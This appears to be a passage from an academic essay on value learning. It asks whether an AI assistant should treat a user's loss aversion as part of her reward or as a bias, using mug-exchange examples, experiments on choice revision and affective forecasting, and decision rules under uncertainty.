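There may be no neutral frame, so the free-choice group's choices may not reveal intrinsic utility directly, even though those students had nothing to lose. In the mug example, a student who owns neither good sees both as gains. The chocolate scores 2.8 and the mug 2, a difference of 0.8, while their intrinsic utilities differ by only 0.4. She would put up with an inconvenience worth 0.6 to get the chocolate instead of the mug, which is too much on the bias reading. Her reference point may also not be empty, because if she has heard that she will probably get a mug, she may already feel that she is losing it.

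One can reply that a frame needn't be perfectly neutral to be useful. As long as the same weights apply to both goods, the free-choice group ranks them correctly by intrinsic utility and misjudges only the size of the difference. The ranking may be enough for a program choosing between a mug and a chocolate bar. But this reply works only if intrinsic utility is the right standard, so it doesn't help a designer who hasn't yet decided whether to treat loss aversion as reward or as bias.

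### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to challenge a preference for the status quo in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Their example is people who object to raising human intelligence but would also object to lowering it. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were the best one, so Bostrom and Ord put the burden on the objectors to explain why a change in either direction would make things worse. If the objectors can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

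We can ask a similar question of a mug owner who refuses to swap her mug for chocolate. Had she received the chocolate, would she have refused to swap it for a mug? If so, she can't defend both refusals by saying she likes one good better. She needs a reason that favours whichever good she has.

The test shows that her reason for keeping the mug isn't that it is better, but she may well have another good reason. Bostrom and Ord accept that the burden of making a change can justify leaving things alone, whichever direction the change would go, and minding the loss of a possession looks like such a burden. The test works better for questions of public policy, where objectors usually claim that the outcome itself would be worse.

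Bostrom and Ord also have a second version, meant to account for the drawbacks of change itself. In it, a pollutant is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people use a permanent medical treatment to cancel its effect. Years later the pollutant disappears, and intelligence will rise above its old level unless people act to prevent it. Someone who wouldn't prevent the rise can hardly think that higher intelligence is bad in itself.

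For the mug owner, a rough equivalent is a mistaken delivery that replaces her mug with chocolate. If she can swap back a week later but doesn't want to, the chocolate can't be much worse for her than the mug. But a loss-averse person would refuse to swap back whether her loss aversion is part of her reward or a bias, because by then she would be giving up the chocolate.

Bostrom and Ord stress that people bear the burden of a change once, while its benefits can last a long time. Suppose the mug owner can swap her mug for a better one that gives her 1.4 a week instead of 1, and that the gain-loss term, 1.4 − 2 = −0.6, applies only in the first week. On the reward reading, swapping leaves her 0.2 worse off after one week and 0.2 better off after two. The two readings therefore agree about durable goods that are clearly better, provided the reference point soon moves to the new good.

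### Letting people revise their choices

The decision theorist Leonard Savage noticed that some of his choices between gambles broke a principle he accepted. He changed the choices and wrote in 1954 that he had corrected an error. A designer can generalize this into the premise that a person wants what she chooses after seeing that her choices conflict and having a chance to change them. The premise is attractive because the person decides what was a mistake. Unlike the other two premises, it doesn't settle the mug case in advance, because she might decide that ownership shouldn't matter or she might stand by both refusals.

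Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, built an experiment around this idea. They first showed 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students, a set of rules for choosing between lotteries. One rule, transitivity, requires that someone who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. For each rule, participants said whether they wanted a choice made for them by following it or preferred to choose for themselves, and the answer could determine what they were paid. They then chose between lotteries in 33 problems that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules in them. Finally, each participant saw where her choices conflicted with a rule she had selected. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

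About 85 percent selected each of the six standard rules. To check that people weren't accepting rules just to please the experimenters, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule, such as one that picks C over A in the example above. Only about 10 percent selected these. A second experiment, with 500 online participants, tested only the independence rule, which implies that someone who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it after both are mixed in the same way with a third.

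| Rule in conflict with the choices | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people changed their choices much more readily to fit a sensible rule than to fit its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the participants' own standards, though they do not claim this of violations in general. Online, people were just as willing to change their choices to fit a deliberately bad rule as a sensible one. Inattention may partly explain the online result, since participants who understood the instructions less well were more likely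 to select the bad rule in the first place. Even so, the result shows that people can change a choice without correcting a mistake.

Online participants who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit the independence rule in 36 percent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17 percent. Those who scored above average did the two about equally often (27 and 30 percent). If careful thought led people to change their choices to fit the rule, one would expect the opposite pattern.

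In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, presented the same investments in several ways, and did not state any rules. A student might see an investment first as two successive chance events and later as one event with the combined probabilities. When her choices differed, the program showed her both and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices.

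The 237 students who took part twice, a few weeks apart, revised conflicting choices 46.0 percent of the time. They also answered the same question about pairs of choices that already agreed and changed only 1.9 percent of these, so the question alone didn't prompt the revisions. By the end of the second session, the share of possible conflicts that occurred had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 percent.

Neither experiment tested loss aversion over possessions. Nielsen and Rehbeck's prizes ranged from $0 to $30, and Benjamin and colleagues' outcomes were yearly incomes in retirement, so nobody could lose money or had to hand anything back. Benjamin and colleagues came closest by testing the principle that a choice between a safe and a risky investment shouldn't depend on whether one has already turned down a different safe investment. Students violated it in 13.9 percent of possible cases at the start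 and 14.2 percent at the end, while violations of every other principle fell substantially.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest that some people may really care about regret, or about a reference point set by the option they gave up. If so, some of their reference dependence remains after they reconsider their choices, which would support treating it as part of their reward. But the evidence is thin. It concerns a minority of choices, and a simple model in which the rejected investment shifts the reference point predicted more risk-taking than the students showed.

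Two older studies that Benjamin and colleagues review are closer to the subject. McNeil, Pauker and Tversky (1988) and Druckman (2001) described the same risky options in terms of lives saved, lives lost or both. The change in wording can move the reference point without changing any outcome. People who saw both descriptions made choices that fell, on average, between those of people who saw only one. Seeing both frames evidently didn't lead everyone to treat one of them as the mistake.

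### Reconsidering a mug

A similar test for mugs would need each person to choose twice, once as the owner of a mug and once as the owner of a chocolate bar. Knetsch's students made one choice each, so none of them had contradicted herself. Suppose a student declines to trade a mug for a chocolate bar one week, and declines the reverse trade the next. If an experimenter shows her both decisions and she says that they should match, she is treating ownership as irrelevant.

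But she still has to say which good she wants, and she may be holding one of them when she does. If the chocolate is worth 1.4, she would tend to settle on whichever good she was holding. Her revised choices would then be consistent with each other but still depend on what she owned when the experimenter asked. The experimenter could detect this by asking half the students while they hold one good and half while they hold the other, and could try to avoid it by asking when they hold neither.

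The wording could matter as much as the timing. The same two decisions can be described as inconsistent ("You chose the mug over the chocolate, and then the chocolate over the mug") or as consistent ("Both times, you kept what was yours"). An experimenter who uses the first description suggests that ownership doesn't matter before the student can say whether it does. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk (2026)* makes a related criticism of two existing tests for mistakes, saying that both involve some sort of "education" or "preaching". Another project, *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, investigates whether the way lotteries are presented affects which choices people regard as mistakes.

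The students' own explanations in Benjamin and colleagues' experiment give another reason to doubt that reconsidered choices reveal preferences people already had. When students revised a choice, they said 45.7 percent of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38.4 percent of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the principle, but the second suggests that reconsideration had created a new preference. The revised choices were also only slightly more stable than the originals. Agreement between the two sessions was 68.1 percent for first choices and 72.2 percent for final ones, although most students faced different sums in the second session, which would have reduced agreement.

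Defenders can say that experimenters are able to measure and limit this kind of influence. They can ask people to reconsider pairs of answers that already agree, to see how often people change an answer just because someone asks. They can also present opposite rules, to see how often people comply with any rule. Benjamin and colleagues add that methods that explain a principle forcefully probably overstate how many people accept it and that gentler methods probably understate it, so using both should give useful bounds. This is a reasonable way to study pressure from an experimenter, but it helps less with the two descriptions of the mug decisions, because a researcher would first have to know which description was neutral.

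Nielsen and Rehbeck's method could reduce the problem of timing. They say it would work for most decision rules. Before handing out any goods, a researcher could offer people the rule "Swap what I have for anything I would have picked over it if I owned neither," and also offer the opposite rule as a check. People who accept the first rule would be asking a program to treat their loss aversion as a bias, and people who reject it would be asking the program to respect their loss aversion. The program could then treat users differently, which a single value of π for everyone doesn't allow.

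Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because her answer about the rule is one more piece of behaviour. It overrides her later refusals to trade only if we assume that a general decision made in advance should take priority over a particular one. Many people would accept that assumption for a resolution to stop smoking, but it is less obvious for a keepsake, where the person who agreed to the rule may have failed to imagine how attached she would become. In about a third of the conflicts that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants faced, people kept both the rule and the choices that broke it, so a program could not use their answers to decide which to follow.

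### Whether there is an inner chooser to recover

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to the whole idea of correcting choices. They argue that behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist tries to work out what the agent would have chosen without the shell. In their view, psychology gives no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

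Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. Economists often infer that he has a true preference and that the display interferes with it. Infante and co-authors ask what would happen if he had perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. He might still feel more like cake when he sees the cake first. This wouldn't be an error of reasoning, because logic doesn't require his desires to be independent of the display.

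A mug owner could be in the same position. She might still want the mug more when it is hers, even after we removed every false belief and reasoning error. In that case she has no underlying preference between the mug and the chocolate apart from her loss aversion, and *d* in the equations above doesn't measure anything about her. This criticism is strongest against the exclusion restriction and Bleichrodt and co-authors' correction. It is weaker against the reward reading, which allows what she wants to depend on what she owns.

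Bernheim and Rangel can answer that their criterion doesn't need an inner agent. It compares actual choices and leaves options unranked where those choices conflict. But they conflict in most of the cases that matter for loss aversion, and Bernheim and Rangel recommend refining the criterion. A natural refinement is to disregard choices made under frames that impair judgment, but applying it to mug owners requires a reason to think that owning a mug impairs judgment.

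Benjamin and colleagues borrow a different reply from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. An economist can attribute error-free preferences to someone without claiming that they already exist in her head. They are an account of what matters most to her, which she can confirm or dispute. On this view, it isn't a problem that reconsidering her choices partly creates her preferences, as long as she accepts the result as her own. The reply is most convincing when she would reach much the same conclusion however the experimenter put the question. It is less convincing when her answer depends on the wording or on which good she is holding, because she could then sincerely accept either of two conflicting accounts.

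The criticism matters more in practice when the options are closer in value. If the chocolate is worth three times as much as the mug, a loss-averse mug owner will trade for it, a chocolate owner will keep it and someone with neither will choose it, so a program can act without a theory of inner agents. With the example's weights, the frames lead to different choices only when neither good is worth more than 1.5 times the other. Within that range, there may be no fact about which good a person wants apart from what she owns.

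## Settling the question by how losses feel

A designer can also set choices aside and ask how people feel after they give something up. This assumes that a person's reward is what she experiences, so loss aversion is a bias to the extent that losses count for more in her choices than in her experience. Like letting people reconsider, this assumption doesn't decide the mug case in advance, and it doesn't require an inner chooser with consistent preferences. Parting with a mug may hurt as much as owners' choices imply, or hardly at all, and psychologists have tried to find out which.

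### Decision utility and experienced utility

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, distinguish two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is roughly what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. Their example is a man with severe amnesia who has two toasters, one of which shocks him. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. His decision utilities for the toasters are equal, but his experienced utilities are very different, and a record of his choices would show only the decision utilities.

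Most experiences last for a while, so they start from instant utility, the pleasure or distress of a single moment. If *u*(*t*) is instant utility at time *t*, the total over an episode of length *T* is

$$\text{total utility} = \int_0^T v\big(u(t)\big)\,dt$$

where the function *v* converts the person's reports into a common unit and gives a neutral moment a value of 0. They also define predicted utility, which is what a person believes an outcome will feel like. A loss-averse owner might predict her feelings correctly, or she might keep her mug to avoid a pain that would never have come.

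Suppose she chooses with the weights of the mug example, 1 for gains and 2 for losses, and suppose gains feel as good as that weight implies. Let ρ (rho) be how strongly she feels a loss relative to a gain of the same size. Trading a mug worth *m* for chocolate worth *c* then improves her experience if

$$c + c - \rho m > m, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad \frac{c}{m} > \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

If losses feel twice as strong as equal gains (ρ = 2), her choice weight of λ = 2 is fully justified, and she is right to trade, as she does, only for something worth more than 1.5 times her mug. If losses and gains feel equally strong (ρ = 1), she should trade for anything worth more than the mug. When the chocolate is worth 1.4 times the mug, the break-even ratio is ρ = 1.8, so a program would need quite an accurate estimate of ρ to choose correctly whether to make the swap.

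With ρ = 1, the swap leaves her better off, as it does on the bias reading, but by 0.8 instead of 0.4. The gain is larger because the pleasure of getting something new now counts as part of her reward.

### Predicted and actual feelings

*Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, 2006) tested whether people predict these feelings correctly. The first study had 54 participants and used a game of guessing playing-card suits. Some participants received $5, played, and finished either $4 up or $4 down, depending on their assigned condition. They then rated their happiness every 30 seconds for two minutes. The rest watched the computer play and predicted how they would have felt.

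The forecasters expected the loss to change their mood more than the gain. At the first three ratings the gap was at least 0.88 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call large. They also expected the loss to feel much worse than it did for the people who actually lost (by more than 0.93 standard deviations at every rating). But only 25 people played, and the winners were no happier than the losers. This makes the study weak evidence about ρ, because mood ratings that don't differ between winners and losers can't show whether winning or losing had the stronger effect.

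In the second study, 51 students received $5 and then won another $5 or lost $3 on a coin toss. Each student predicted their feelings before the toss, then rated them just after it and again ten minutes later. Most people would decline this gamble. When Kermer and colleagues offered similar gambles to 21 other people, 16 refused to risk $3, and the average amount they would risk was $1.86. The students expected losing $3 to affect them more than winning $5. Those who won felt about as they had predicted, but those who lost felt 1.18 standard deviations better than they had predicted.

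Part of the reason seems to be what the losers thought about. Before the toss, 42 percent of them predicted that they would think about still being $2 ahead, but 75 percent did afterwards. Disappointment came up in 63 percent of their predictions and 29 percent of their later reports.

Kermer and colleagues found no evidence that losing had more impact than winning, but the loss was $3 and the gain was $5. If the two felt equally strong, a dollar lost would still count for about 1.67 times as much as a dollar won. For a ratio of 2, the loss would need to feel only 1.2 times as strong as the gain, a difference that is hard to detect with 51 students. So the study is good evidence that people overestimate the pain of small losses, but much weaker evidence that small losses have no more impact than equal gains.

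The students were also gambling with money they had just received, so they could easily feel they had come out ahead. Kermer and colleagues reply that people in endowment experiments quickly come to regard such gifts as their own, and that their students did expect the loss to hurt. They accept that larger losses may really hurt more than equal gains please, but think people would overestimate that pain too.

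If felt pain caused loss aversion, people who weigh losses heavily when choosing should suffer more when they lose. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) review the evidence and find no such relationship between loss aversion in choice and happiness after an outcome. Their review relies partly on the study by Kermer and colleagues, so it is not wholly independent support.

### Whether pleasure and pain share a scale

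All of these comparisons assume that a point of unhappiness is as large as a point of happiness. Kermer and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be. McGraw, Larsen and colleagues argue in *Comparing Gains and Losses* (2010) that people naturally judge a loss against other losses and a gain against other gains. A "moderate" loss could then feel much stronger than a "moderate" gain, just as a tall child can be shorter than a short adult.

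McGraw and colleagues asked people to imagine a gamble with equal chances of winning or losing $200. On a bipolar scale, which runs from pain through neutral to pleasure, people rated losing about as painful as winning was pleasant. When asked which would feel more intense, most people said the loss. They prefer the direct comparison, partly because it predicted whether people would accept the gamble.

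Selecting the scale of feeling that best matches people's choices is sensible for someone who wants to predict those choices, but it is circular for a designer who wants to know whether they are mistaken. If people overweight losses when they choose, they may also overweight them when they compare two imagined outcomes. The scale that best matches their choices would then be the one that best reproduces the error. Researchers who look for a value signal in the brain by correlating activity with choice have the same problem.

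Mellers, Yin and Berman (2021), in *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking*, defend the bipolar scale but argue that the problem is treating its zero as people's starting point. Researchers had usually assumed that people feel neutral before they gamble. When Berman and Mellers asked 151 people how they felt beforehand, only 17 percent said neutral, and the average was 1.34 on a scale from −5 to 5. The same people expected to feel 4.26 after winning $200 and −3.54 after losing it. Measured from zero, the loss has 0.83 times the effect of the gain. Measured from the average starting mood, the loss lowers mood by 4.88 and the gain raises it by 2.92, a ratio of 1.67. The same ratings therefore give one estimate of ρ below 1 and another above it. Both are estimates of predicted utility, since nobody won or lost anything.

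A correct starting point still wouldn't show that pleasure and pain are measured in the same units. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin compare them to heat and cold, which are in effect two scales joined at a recognisable neutral point. Their function *v* has to convert between the two scales. One could estimate the conversion by asking people to judge episodes that mix pleasure and pain. If ten minutes of pleasure rated 3 exactly offset five minutes of pain rated −3, then pain at that level counts double. But someone who is biased against losses might make this judgment with the same bias, and the estimate of her experienced utility would then include the bias in her decisions.

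### Losses outside the laboratory

Large surveys give the best evidence that some losses hurt more than equal gains help. *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion* (Boyce, Wood and colleagues, 2013) used data on the income and well-being of 28,723 people in Germany and 20,570 in the United Kingdom. In both countries, a fall in income had a larger effect on well-being than an equal rise.

Such a difference could arise without any reference point, because an extra dollar matters less to people who have more. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a fall from $40,000 to $30,000 lowers it about 1.3 times as much as a rise from $40,000 to $50,000 increases it. Boyce and colleagues report that diminishing benefits don't explain their result. They conclude that loss aversion applies to experienced losses and isn't only an error in forecasting how losses will feel.

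They also point out that earlier studies of income and well-being may therefore have overestimated how much a raise helps. If a raise of $1,000 adds 1 point of well-being and a cut of $1,000 removes 2, a study that fits a single effect to equal numbers of raises and cuts will estimate the effect at 1.5 points.

A larger effect for losses supports a ρ above 1, but that isn't enough to support a choice weight of 2. People's incomes also tend to fall for reasons that are bad in themselves, such as illness or being laid off. Researchers can adjust for the events a survey records, but some of the unhappiness they attribute to lost income may come from events the survey missed.

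Researchers can also study what people do when they are upset, instead of relying on ratings. In 2011 the economists David Card and Gordon Dahl reported that violence by men against their wives and girlfriends rose when the local American football team lost a game it had been expected to win. Unexpected wins made little difference. This fits the idea that people feel losses relative to their expectations. It is weaker evidence about ρ, because police records include violent expressions of anger but no comparable expressions of joy. A win could delight fans as much as a defeat enrages them without appearing in the data.

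### When to ask

The ratio also depends on how long after the loss researchers ask. Suppose the pain of losing a mug starts at 2 and halves every day, while the pleasure of gaining the chocolate starts at 1 and halves every two days. An experimenter who asks immediately finds a ratio of 2, one who asks after two days finds 1, and one who asks after four days finds one half. Summing each feeling over time also gives a ratio of 1, since the weaker feeling fades half as fast. In this example, immediate ratings would support λ = 2 but total experienced utility would not.

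Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin favour the total. They think many poor choices come from judging a transaction by the pain of giving up a good or the pleasure of getting it, rather than by what it is like to have it. By that standard, an owner makes a mistake when she turns down a much better mug because the moment of exchange would be unpleasant, even if she predicts the unpleasantness perfectly.

Measuring a total requires reports throughout the episode, because memory is a poor substitute. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69 percent chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. In a study of colonoscopy patients, the average of the worst and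 final moments of pain predicted how bad people later said the procedure had been (a correlation of 0.67), while its duration barely did (0.03). A program that asked an owner a week later how a trade had gone would collect this kind of memory. Surveys of well-being may have a similar weakness, since they typically ask people to sum up their lives.

Adding up moments is a disputed way to measure a life. The formula requires that the value of one period not depend on what comes before or after it, and that the order of good and bad moments not matter. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, raises philosophical problems with both requirements. Many people would think it worse to own a treasured thing and lose it than to lose it and get it back, even if both stories contained the same number of happy and unhappy hours. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin would answer that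 the feelings must already reflect the difference, because instant utility has to include the effects of earlier and anticipated events. *Back to Kahneman* expresses doubt that researchers can find many experiences that are fully independent of the rest of a person's life and whose measurement captures everything relevant.

### Caring about more than feeling

Suppose a woman owns her late father's mug, and a program could replace it with a perfect copy and sell the original. She would never find out, and the program could spend the money on something she enjoys. If her reward is what she experiences, the program should make the swap. Most people would say that she wanted to keep the mug and that the program took it from her.

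A defender can reply that such cases are rare, and that nobody is deeply attached to a mug an experimenter handed out half an hour ago. That is plausible for Knetsch's students, and it makes experience a more reasonable standard for the exchange experiments than for the contents of someone's house. But the program would have to identify which of her belongings she cares about in this way, and it can't do that from measurements of feeling.

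Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's analysis applies only where "a separate value judgment" has made experienced utility a relevant criterion, and they say that this doesn't cover all human outcomes. Using ratings still requires that judgment, because we have to assume that they measure a feeling and that the feeling is what matters.

The experience standard also rewards a program for changing how an outcome feels without improving the outcome. *Asymmetric Hedonic Contrast* reports eight studies with 4,999 participants in which comparisons affected people's feelings about bad outcomes more than their feelings about good ones. A high reference point reduced the impact of losses more than that of gains, which made gambles involving both more attractive. A program could exploit this by mentioning a large loss before each small one it imposes. Its user would feel better about losing her things, but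 few people would say the program had learned what she wants.

### Why a mug and a salary may differ

*Reference Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023) describes the results from ratings of pleasure and pain as "decidedly mixed". Some of the disagreement may come from real differences between losses, such as their size. *When Gains Loom Larger Than Losses* (Harinck, Van Dijk and colleagues, 2007) found that the usual asymmetry reverses for small outcomes, with gains felt more strongly than losses. It suggests that people can explain away a small loss more easily than a large one.

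Their participants used a bipolar scale, so McGraw and colleagues' criticism applies. Mukherjee, Sahay and colleagues (2017), in *Is loss-aversion magnitude-dependent?*, therefore repeated the test in India with the direct comparison that McGraw and colleagues recommend. They asked 59 people to imagine winning or losing various sums on a coin toss. For 5 rupees, which would buy about as much as 25 US cents, 78 percent said that winning and losing would affect them equally, and 7 percent said losing would affect them more. For 500 rupees, 65 percent said losing would affect them more. In a further experiment, the 500 rupees were a change in the price of something that cost 5,100, and there was no longer a majority who said the loss would affect them more. People seem to judge the size of a loss relative to whatever else they have in mind.

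For a small item such as a mug, people in some surveys have expected a gain to affect them more than a loss, though these surveys compared separate groups on a bipolar scale. Mellers and colleagues studied something closer to an actual exchange. In markets for candy and pens, they asked buyers and sellers how they would feel about trading at different prices. Sellers of a $4.95 bag of candy wanted $5.71 on average, and buyers offered $3.99. Sellers expected a price below their own to displease them more than a price above it by the same amount would please them. But each seller had already named the lowest price she would accept, so her displeasure at a lower price was about a deal she had refused, not about parting with the candy.

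If small gains feel stronger than small losses, the experience standard seems to imply that a program could make someone happier without limit by exchanging her belongings all day. With ρ = 0.5, swapping a mug for chocolate of equal value leaves the owner 0.5 better off, and so does swapping it back. The pleasure would surely wear off, and Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's theory allows for that, since the tenth swap would get a lower rating than the first. A ratio measured on one trade is therefore a poor guide to the effect of many trades.

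A salary cut is a larger and longer-lasting loss than a mug, and it affects what a person can buy every month, so they are less likely to get over it within ten minutes. People could therefore overestimate the pain of losing a mug but be broadly right about the pain of losing income. If so, treating loss aversion as a bias in both cases, or as part of the reward in both, would be wrong for one of them.

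Even "salary" may be too broad a category. Mellers and colleagues asked people to imagine different starting points, then an improvement or a decline of the same size. The ratio in the table is the rated effect of the decline divided by that of the improvement.

| Starting point | Change | Feeling at the start | After the worse change | After the better change | Ratio | Said the loss would feel stronger |
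|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 salary | $10,000 | 1.33 | −2.55 | 2.89 | 2.5 | 75% |
| $20,000 salary | $10,000 | −2.39 | −3.88 | 2.16 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 20-minute commute | 20 minutes | 1.46 | −2.78 | 3.68 | 1.9 | 58% |
| 40-minute commute | 20 minutes | −1.43 | −3.45 | 2.31 | 0.5 | 82% |

Losses had more effect than gains from a pleasant starting point and less effect from an unpleasant one. Mellers and colleagues doubt that the ends of the scale caused this, because the average ratings were some way from −5 and 5. Still, people may bunch their answers near the end of a scale, and someone who already rates their feelings at −2.39 has less room to go down than up.

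The difference would matter to a program that used these ratings as rewards. It would decline an even chance of gaining or losing $10,000 a year for the person on $60,000, whose average rating would fall from 1.33 to 0.17. It would accept the same gamble for the person on $20,000, whose average rating would rise from −2.39 to −0.86, and half the time she would be left with $10,000 a year to live on. When other participants compared the gain and the loss directly, most said the loss would feel stronger at either salary.

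## What a learner should do while the question is open

Reconsidered choices and ratings of feeling have not settled whether loss aversion belongs in the reward, and a program that acts for someone may have to decide before the question is settled. Suppose an assistant can swap an item its user owns, which has an intrinsic utility of 1, for one with an intrinsic utility of 1.2. Her choices fit the weights of the mug example. If loss aversion is a bias, swapping gains her 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. If it is part of her reward, swapping gives her 1.2 + 1.2 − 2 = 0.4, which is 0.6 less than the 1 she gets from keeping her item.

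Let *q* be the probability that the reward reading is right. The expected gain from swapping is

$$0.2\,(1 - q) - 0.6\,q = 0.2 - 0.8\,q$$

which is positive only if *q* is below 0.25. So the assistant should swap only if it is more than 75 percent confident that her loss aversion is a bias. It can't get that confidence from her choices, which are equally likely on both readings, so *q* has to come mostly from its designer.

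A designer who doesn't want to name a probability could tell the assistant to minimise its worst-case regret. Keeping the item costs the user 0.2 if the bias reading is right, and swapping costs her 0.6 if the reward reading is right, so the assistant should keep it. The answer changes as the new item gets better:

| Value of the new item | Gain from swapping, bias reading | Gain from swapping, reward reading | Swap if *q* is below | Choice with the smaller worst-case regret |
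|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.11 | Keep |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.25 | Keep |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.67 | Swap |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Any value | Swap |

This rule makes the same choices as an assistant that thinks the two readings equally likely, so it still relies implicitly on probabilities. Randomising would lower the worst-case expected regret a little. If the assistant swapped a quarter of the time, its expected regret would be 0.15 on either reading, but few people would want it to decide at random whether to swap their belongings.

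A more cautious designer might compare the worst outcome of each choice. Keeping is worth 1 on both readings, and swapping can be worth as little as 0.4. Under this rule, the assistant swaps only when the new item is worth more than 1.5, the same threshold as under the reward reading. A better argument for keeping the item in close cases is that the assistant can still swap it later. If it swaps now and the reward reading is right, changing back would impose a second loss.

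### Whether the two readings share a scale

These calculations assume that 0.2 on one reading and 0.6 on the other are in the same units. Reck and Seibold can do this because utility in their model rises one for one with money spent on other goods, so both readings measure welfare in money. The swap example has no common unit. We could divide every number on the reward reading by 4 and multiply β by 4 without changing the predicted choices. The possible loss from swapping would then shrink from 0.6 to 0.15, so the assistant should swap whenever *q* is below 0.57, and swapping would also have the smaller worst-case regret.

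Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, compare this problem to weighing the interests of different people. They model a benevolent planner who doesn't know which frame reveals what someone really wants, and derive criteria that treat the frames much as a social welfare function treats members of a society. Someone has to decide how much a unit of welfare under one frame counts against a unit under another, as they would when comparing welfare between people.

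Even a shared scale doesn't determine how much is at stake on the bias reading. The *Supplemental Appendix for “The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence”* by Reck and Seibold proves that a model with a payoff for gains and a model without one can fit exactly the same choices. In the swap example, we can remove the payoff for gains, double both intrinsic utilities and subtract 1 when the user loses her item. Keeping now scores 2 and swapping scores 2.4 − 1 = 1.4, so swapping is still worse by 0.6. Someone who owns neither item still scores them at 2 and 2.4. The user's choices therefore can't show which version is right, but on the bias reading the swap now gains her 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the assistant should swap if *q* is below 0.4.

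### Moving a reference point and changing a price

A learner can make some decisions without settling the question. Swapping is better under both readings if the new item is worth more than 1.5. It is also better under both if the improvement is smaller but lasts long enough to outweigh the one-off loss, as with the durable mug in the discussion of the reversal test.

Reck and Seibold look for such agreement in policies that change either a reference point or a price. They divide the effect of each policy on welfare into two parts. The direct effect is the change in welfare if the person goes on behaving as before, and the behavioural effect comes from changes in what she does. For a small rise in the reference point *r*, when the person isn't exactly at it, the effect on her welfare *w* is

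$$w_r = \underbrace{-(1-\pi)\,v_x\,x_r}_{\text{behavioural}} + \underbrace{\pi\,v_r}_{\text{direct}}$$

Subscripts stand for rates of change, so *x<sub>r</sub>* is how much more of the good she buys as *r* rises. On the reward reading (π = 1), only the direct effect counts, because she is already doing what is best for her and a small change in her behaviour makes almost no difference to her welfare. On the bias reading (π = 0), the gain-loss term isn't part of her welfare, so there is no direct effect. But she is making a mistake, and any change in her behaviour makes it bigger or smaller.

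Suppose a woman's welfare is highest when she goes to 10 concerts a year, and going to *x* concerts lowers it by 0.05(*x* − 10)². She also chooses as if she lost 0.5 for each concert short of the number she regards as normal. She goes to 12 if 12 is normal, but only to 15 if 16 is normal, because the sixteenth would reduce her welfare by slightly more than the loss it prevents. The table shows how her welfare changes if something lowers the number she regards as normal by one.

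| Concerts she regards as normal | Concerts she attends | Change in welfare, bias reading | Change in welfare, reward reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| 16 | 15 | 0 | +0.5 |

The effects differ in size between the two readings but never have opposite signs. Reck and Seibold's Proposition 1 generalises this result. It requires the gain-loss term to depend only on the distance from the reference point, to be zero there, and to be steeper just below it than just above. The term must also be monotonic over losses and, separately, over gains, and each further unit of loss must count as much as the one before. Under these conditions, moving a reference point can't help someone on one reading and harm her on the other, though it may have no effect on her on one of the readings.

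If each further loss counts for less, a reference point far above what someone can actually get has little influence on what she does. Raising it further can then improve her choices if loss aversion is a bias, but only adds to her losses if loss aversion is part of her reward.

Decisions about prices, however, depend on which reading is right. Suppose the woman regards 16 concerts as normal, and the government taxes each ticket by 0.1 and returns the money to her as a fixed sum. She now goes to 14 concerts. On the bias reading she is 0.45 better off, because she was going to too many. On the reward reading she is 0.05 worse off, because the tax has pushed her further below what she regards as normal. Reck and Seibold conclude that the best corrective tax is zero on the reward reading and can be large on the bias reading.

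Agreement about the sign of a reference-point effect also depends on an assumption that choices can't test. Reck and Seibold describe an alternative to loss aversion, which they call gain discounting, in which people give too little weight to anything above the reference point. Suppose the woman would be best off with 15 concerts but chooses as if each one above her norm were worth 0.5 less than it is. She would still go to 10, 12 and 15 concerts in the three rows of the table. But under gain discounting, she goes to too few when 12 is normal, and raising the norm to 13 would make her 0.25 better off on both readings. Reck and Seibold prefer loss aversion because of psychological and neural evidence, including the amygdala study. That evidence helps in choosing between the two forms of gain-loss term, though it can't settle the value of π.

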